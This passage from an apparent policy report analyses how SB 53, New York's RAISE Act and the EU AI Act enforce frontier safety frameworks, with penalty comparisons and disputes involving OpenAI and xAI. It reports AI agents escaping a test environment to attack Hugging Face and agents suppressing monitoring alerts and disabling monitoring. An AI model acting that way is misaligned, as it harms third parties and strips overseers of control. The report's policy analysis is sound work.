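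But companies were weakening their promises well before these laws applied. By Zhu's count, OpenAI materially changed 32 existing commitments in April 2025 and weakened or removed 30 of them. xAI's December 2025 framework, revised for SB 53, strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened. This is the opposite of what we would expect if legal exposure were the main cause of weaker promises.

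xAI's earlier revision shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the February 2025 draft with the August version. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it may do so. xAI's lawyers may have had the EU duties and California's bill in mind, or the company may simply have found the draft too demanding.

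The reply to the worry is that a voluntary promise is worth little if the company can ignore it. The SaferAI researchers note that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version a month later. The researchers accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability.

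A framework's text can become weaker without the company's practice getting worse. Suppose a company promises to test its models every three months but tests them only twice a year. If a new law leads it to promise two tests a year, the framework is weaker on paper, but the testing stays the same and the public gains a promise that a court can enforce. The change is a real loss only if the company would have kept the stronger promise, and published texts cannot show whether it would have.

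This reply has a serious weakness, because a promise must be specific to be enforceable. A company that says it "may consider" outside testing can skip it every time without breaking its promise, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. SB 53 lets companies avoid much of their legal risk through such vague wording, while the EU Code's tiers limit this somewhat. The specificity standard in New York's original RAISE Act would have limited it more, but legislators dropped that standard.

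The reply therefore holds only for specific promises. The evidence so far does not show that the laws made frameworks thinner overall, but SB 53 does little to stop a company from thinning its own. A minimum standard of specificity would address that problem better than a higher fine, which would also give companies more reason to be vague.

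## Enforcement and the cost of being late

As of late November 2026, no authority was publicly known to have penalised a developer because its framework was late, missing, too thin or not followed. New York's duties had not yet begun. The closest case was California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the safety of its testing, which the state filed on 16 November under older laws, not SB 53's penalty clause.

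### Penalties compared with revenue

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer over its framework, for up to $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties have no right to sue for noncompliance. Employees can sue, but only over breaches of their whistleblower protections.

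A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of what it takes in each year. A company at the threshold would earn $1 million in about 17.5 hours, and one with $20 billion in yearly revenue would earn it in about 26 minutes.

The table shows the maximum penalty for one violation as a share of yearly revenue, with the revenue in each law's own currency.

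| Law | Maximum for one violation | Revenue of 500 million | Revenue of 20 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 3% | 3% |

For the larger company, the EU maximum is €600 million.

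The American penalties could accumulate because they apply to each violation. SB 53 does not specify whether a framework that is missing for 100 days counts as one violation or 100, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $100 million. New York's law is clearer about failure to register, which carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. A company that failed to register for a year would owe $365,000 plus its share of the office's costs, much less than the maximum penalty for a single breach of its framework.

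### Late, missing and thin frameworks

A missing framework is the easiest failure to prove in California, because anyone can check the company's website. The Attorney General would still have to show the Act covers the company, which could mean obtaining computing figures the company has never published.

Lateness is harder to prove if the company already had a safety policy online, as OpenAI did before it published its compliance document in May 2026. The Attorney General would then have to show that the older policy failed to address at least one of the Act's ten matters.

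The California State Assembly's committee analysis summarises SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could comply with a thin framework by admitting what it does not do. The summary does not bind a court, but California courts consult such documents when a statute is unclear.

In the EU, the AI Office should notice a late framework more easily, because signatories have to send it their frameworks. But the deadline is in the Code, and the Commission's fines are for breaking the AI Act. To fine a company for being late, the Commission would probably have to find that it had failed in a duty under the Act, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and use the missing framework as evidence.

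### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's complaint of February 2026 shows why it is hard to establish that a company broke its own framework. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to receive that rating. According to Nolan, the Midas Project argued that the rating triggered safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

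OpenAI replied that a High rating alone did not require the safeguards. In the safety report it released with the model, it said they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The Attorney General would have to win two arguments, one of them about what the framework meant when OpenAI released the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks.

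The other argument is about what the model could do. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but a court would need to know what the internal tests found and how hard the company had tried to bring out the model's abilities.

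If OpenAI had written that every model rated High must have a named safeguard before release, the state would need to prove only the rating, the release date and the absence of the safeguard.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has taken no public action on the complaint or on the Midas Project's later complaint about risk assessments for newer models. The office may have accepted OpenAI's reading, but it could also have investigated without announcing it or decided that the case was too uncertain to bring.

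### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents.

Several states responded. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, although Alabama is not one of the three states with a framework law. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served his own subpoena at the end of September. He was already formally investigating the attack, and his department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

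California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The alleged conduct is close to what SB 53 prohibits, but Bonta brought his two claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

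The older laws have advantages for the state. SB 53's penalty clause allows only monetary penalties, while Bonta is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also doesn't have to show a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Under the nuisance claim, he can argue that unsafe testing endangers the public, whatever OpenAI wrote in its framework.

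The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state would need to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. How violations are counted could therefore matter more than the penalty for each one. SB 53 might still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice.

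OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, because the reporting duty doesn't cover a loss of control that injures nobody. Another event is closer to a reportable incident. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would have had to report this only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

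The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be for a state to get evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did tell his office that, by its own count, it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address its models' behaviour and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. He said the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

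### The EU's first months of enforcement

The leniency that the Commission promised signatories for the first year cost it little, because it could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission can now fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the EU AI Act. Article 101 also allows fines, up to the same maximum, if a provider fails to answer a formal request for information, gives an incorrect or misleading answer, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. The Commission must consider a provider's commitments under the Code of Practice when it sets the amount, so signing may reduce a fine.

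The Commission sent requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining these powers. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach, but a provider that responds inadequately risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its turnover for the response alone. In California, by contrast, an Attorney General who is dissatisfied with the response to a subpoena has to ask a court to enforce it.

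No fine over a framework has become public. This is weak evidence of compliance, since the powers to fine are only a few months old and the Commission must let a provider respond before fining it.

### The federal challenge to state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. The order did not suspend SB 53, because a president cannot repeal a state law. Overriding one would take an act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation.

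Anthropic published its compliance document eight days after the order and xAI 19 days after, without waiting to find out whether SB 53 would survive. Both already had most of the text, so publishing took little work. A company that held off because it expected the order to block SB 53 would have been in breach from the law's first day if it was wrong.

The Federal Communications Commission had suggested in September 2025 that it might use its regulatory authority to override state AI laws. Bonta joined 23 attorneys general in opposing this in a letter dated 18 December, a week after the president's order, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

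Almost a year later, SB 53 is still in force, and no federal lawsuit against it appears to have been filed. Other states were not deterred either. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

The White House has meanwhile turned to voluntary standards. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the heads of leading AI companies met Trump in late September 2026 and signed an accord promising "robust internal controls". Like the Seoul Commitments, the accord relies on companies to keep their word. That same month, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. Bonta supports federal rules but opposes using them to stop states from making their own.

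A federal statute is probably the main threat to the state laws. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be in danger, but the lawsuit against OpenAI might continue because it relies on laws that apply to every business.

### How California is implementing SB 53

California still has important choices to make about applying SB 53. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "trust but verify" approach. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence. Government bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims.

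The state's open choices include how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents so that the serious ones get attention. Until the state settles the level of detail, it would find it hard to sue over a thin framework, because the company could reply that nobody had told it how much detail was enough.

The report also says that SB 53 leaves work unfinished. California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, and it needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also has to prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research, which could make capabilities advance much faster.

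Ziosi and colleagues see the Act mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. By that standard, a year without a penalty is not necessarily a failure, though it would be if companies were disclosing little and nobody was checking. Some of the people behind the report know the problems well but also have close ties to the subject. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

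Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. From 1 January 2027, he must also publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about employees' disclosures under SB 53, according to ZwillGen. This should give the public its first indication of whether insiders are using the Act.

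### Whether light penalties are enough

Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) called $1 million per violation a high ceiling that was likely to encourage companies to comply and document their practices. The documents that Anthropic and xAI published in December 2025 fit that view. When Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law, he said SB 53 required companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Companies may not need the threat of a large fine to meet such light requirements.

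*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the Act, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

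A simple calculation helps to separate these arguments. Suppose a company gains G from breaking the law, has a probability p of being caught and penalised, and would pay a fine F for each of n violations. In purely financial terms, breaking the law pays if

G > p × n × F

For a company that fails to publish a framework, G is roughly the cost of preparing the document, and p is high because everyone can see that it is missing. If the document would cost $200,000 and the company has a 90 percent chance of paying the full $1 million penalty, publishing is cheaper than the expected penalty of $900,000.

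The result is very different for a company that publishes a framework and then quietly skips a test it promised. Suppose skipping the test lets the company release a model two weeks early and earn an extra $20 million. If it has a 10 percent chance of paying a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty is $100,000. Even if it were certain to pay for one violation, it would still be $19 million ahead. Under the maximum EU fine, a company with €20 billion in turnover and the same 10 percent chance of paying would face an expected fine of €60 million, more than a gain of €20 million.

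These numbers are invented, and they omit much of what a company could lose. Customers might leave if they learned the company had ignored its own safety promises, and a proven breach could help other states or investors sue. A court could also order the company to change how it tests models, as Bonta is asking in the OpenAI case. For a company that cares about its reputation, these losses could be far larger than SB 53's penalty.

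But they all depend on someone discovering the breach. Light penalties are therefore probably enough to make companies publish frameworks, but probably too weak to make them follow those frameworks when doing so is expensive. Raising the maximum fine would help less than it seems if the chance of being caught stayed close to zero. The yearly independent audits that Illinois will require address that problem more directly, if auditors can see the test results as well as the published text.

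OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, the company's global affairs team also called for California to adopt stronger rules than the Act contains. One expert told the magazine that this might help prevent a catastrophe, but might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. The second possibility is a good reason to judge each proposed rule by what it would let outsiders check, whoever supports it.
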